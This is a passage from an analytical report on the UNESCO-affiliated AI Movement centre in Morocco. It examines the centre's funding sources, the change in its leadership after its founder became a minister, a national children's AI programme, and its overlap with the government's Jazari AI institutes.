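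The evidence that the designation has attracted investment is weaker still. No budget for 2024 or later appears to be public. The funding that the partners have announced since the designation comes through UNESCO, UM6P and the OCP Foundation, which already worked together before it. The centre may have gained other, undisclosed contracts or donors, but no available evidence shows that the UNESCO label brought in a new investor.

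OCP's role also complicates UM6P's statement that host states finance Category 2 centres directly. OCP is state-owned, so its contribution is public money in a broad sense, but it does not come from the government's budget. Income from contracts with private companies is even further from state funding. The agreement presumably specifies whether the government must cover a shortfall if OCP or the companies pay less.

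### New leadership and the Jazari institutes

El Fallah Seghrouchni, the centre's founding head, left a few months after the forum. On 23 October 2024 she became Morocco's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform, according to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Morocco Strengthens UN Partnerships on AI and South-South Cooperation* that she still held the post in June 2026, when she met senior UN officials.

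Btissam El Khamlichi, a professor of AI at the centre, became its general director. She specializes in AI for sustainable resources, and UM6P assigned her to lead projects on ethical AI for sustainable development in Africa. El Fallah Seghrouchni became honorary president.

The centre thus has a close link to the ministry responsible for Morocco's digital policy, which may help it obtain projects and money. Its former head also serves in the government that is a party to the tripartite agreement, which could make it awkward for officials to criticise the centre's work. UM6P did not say whether the honorary presidency carries any powers, and there is no public evidence that it has caused a conflict of interest.

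The most recent well-documented project with UNESCO is in Morocco. In October 2025 the government launched a national programme to teach children about digital technology and AI. Three ministries, including El Fallah Seghrouchni's, set it up with AI Movement "under the supervision of UNESCO", according to Global Government Forum's *Morocco launches national AI and digital skills programme for children* (2025). The first phase covered 12 cities, with 65 trained youth facilitators, and the organizers planned to extend the programme to all of Morocco's youth centres. The programme uses the UNESCO connection for national policy and does not add to the centre's work in other African countries.

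Neither UNESCO nor the centre appears to have published an annual report or an evaluation of the centre's work under the agreement by December 2026, though an evaluation may not yet have been due. The 5,000 goal and the $6 million programme both run into 2027, so some of the missing results could still appear.

The government has also started a separate network of AI institutes called Jazari. El Fallah Seghrouchni's ministry launched the first in April 2025 as part of the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy. She later told parliament that the network would extend across the country's regions, as Middle East AI News' *Morocco to create AI CoE network nationwide* reported. The institutes are meant to connect universities, companies and public bodies in fields such as agriculture, renewable energy, tourism and health.

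In March 2026 three ministries signed an agreement in Fez for a Jazari institute devoted to industry. It will work on robotics, industrial data and connected machines, support start-ups and train specialists. The partners are four universities from Fez, Meknes and Ifrane. *Morocco Creates JAZARI Industry X.0 Institute to Support AI Integration in Industry* (Njoya, 2026) does not list UM6P among them.

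The Jazari institutes serve Moroccan regions and industries, while AI Movement has UNESCO status and a declared focus on Africa. Their work still overlaps in health, energy and training, and they may compete for the same researchers, company contracts and public money. If the government relies on the Jazari network for its domestic needs, AI Movement could spend more time on work in other African countries. In late 2025, the government was still using the centre for national work as well, through the children's programme.
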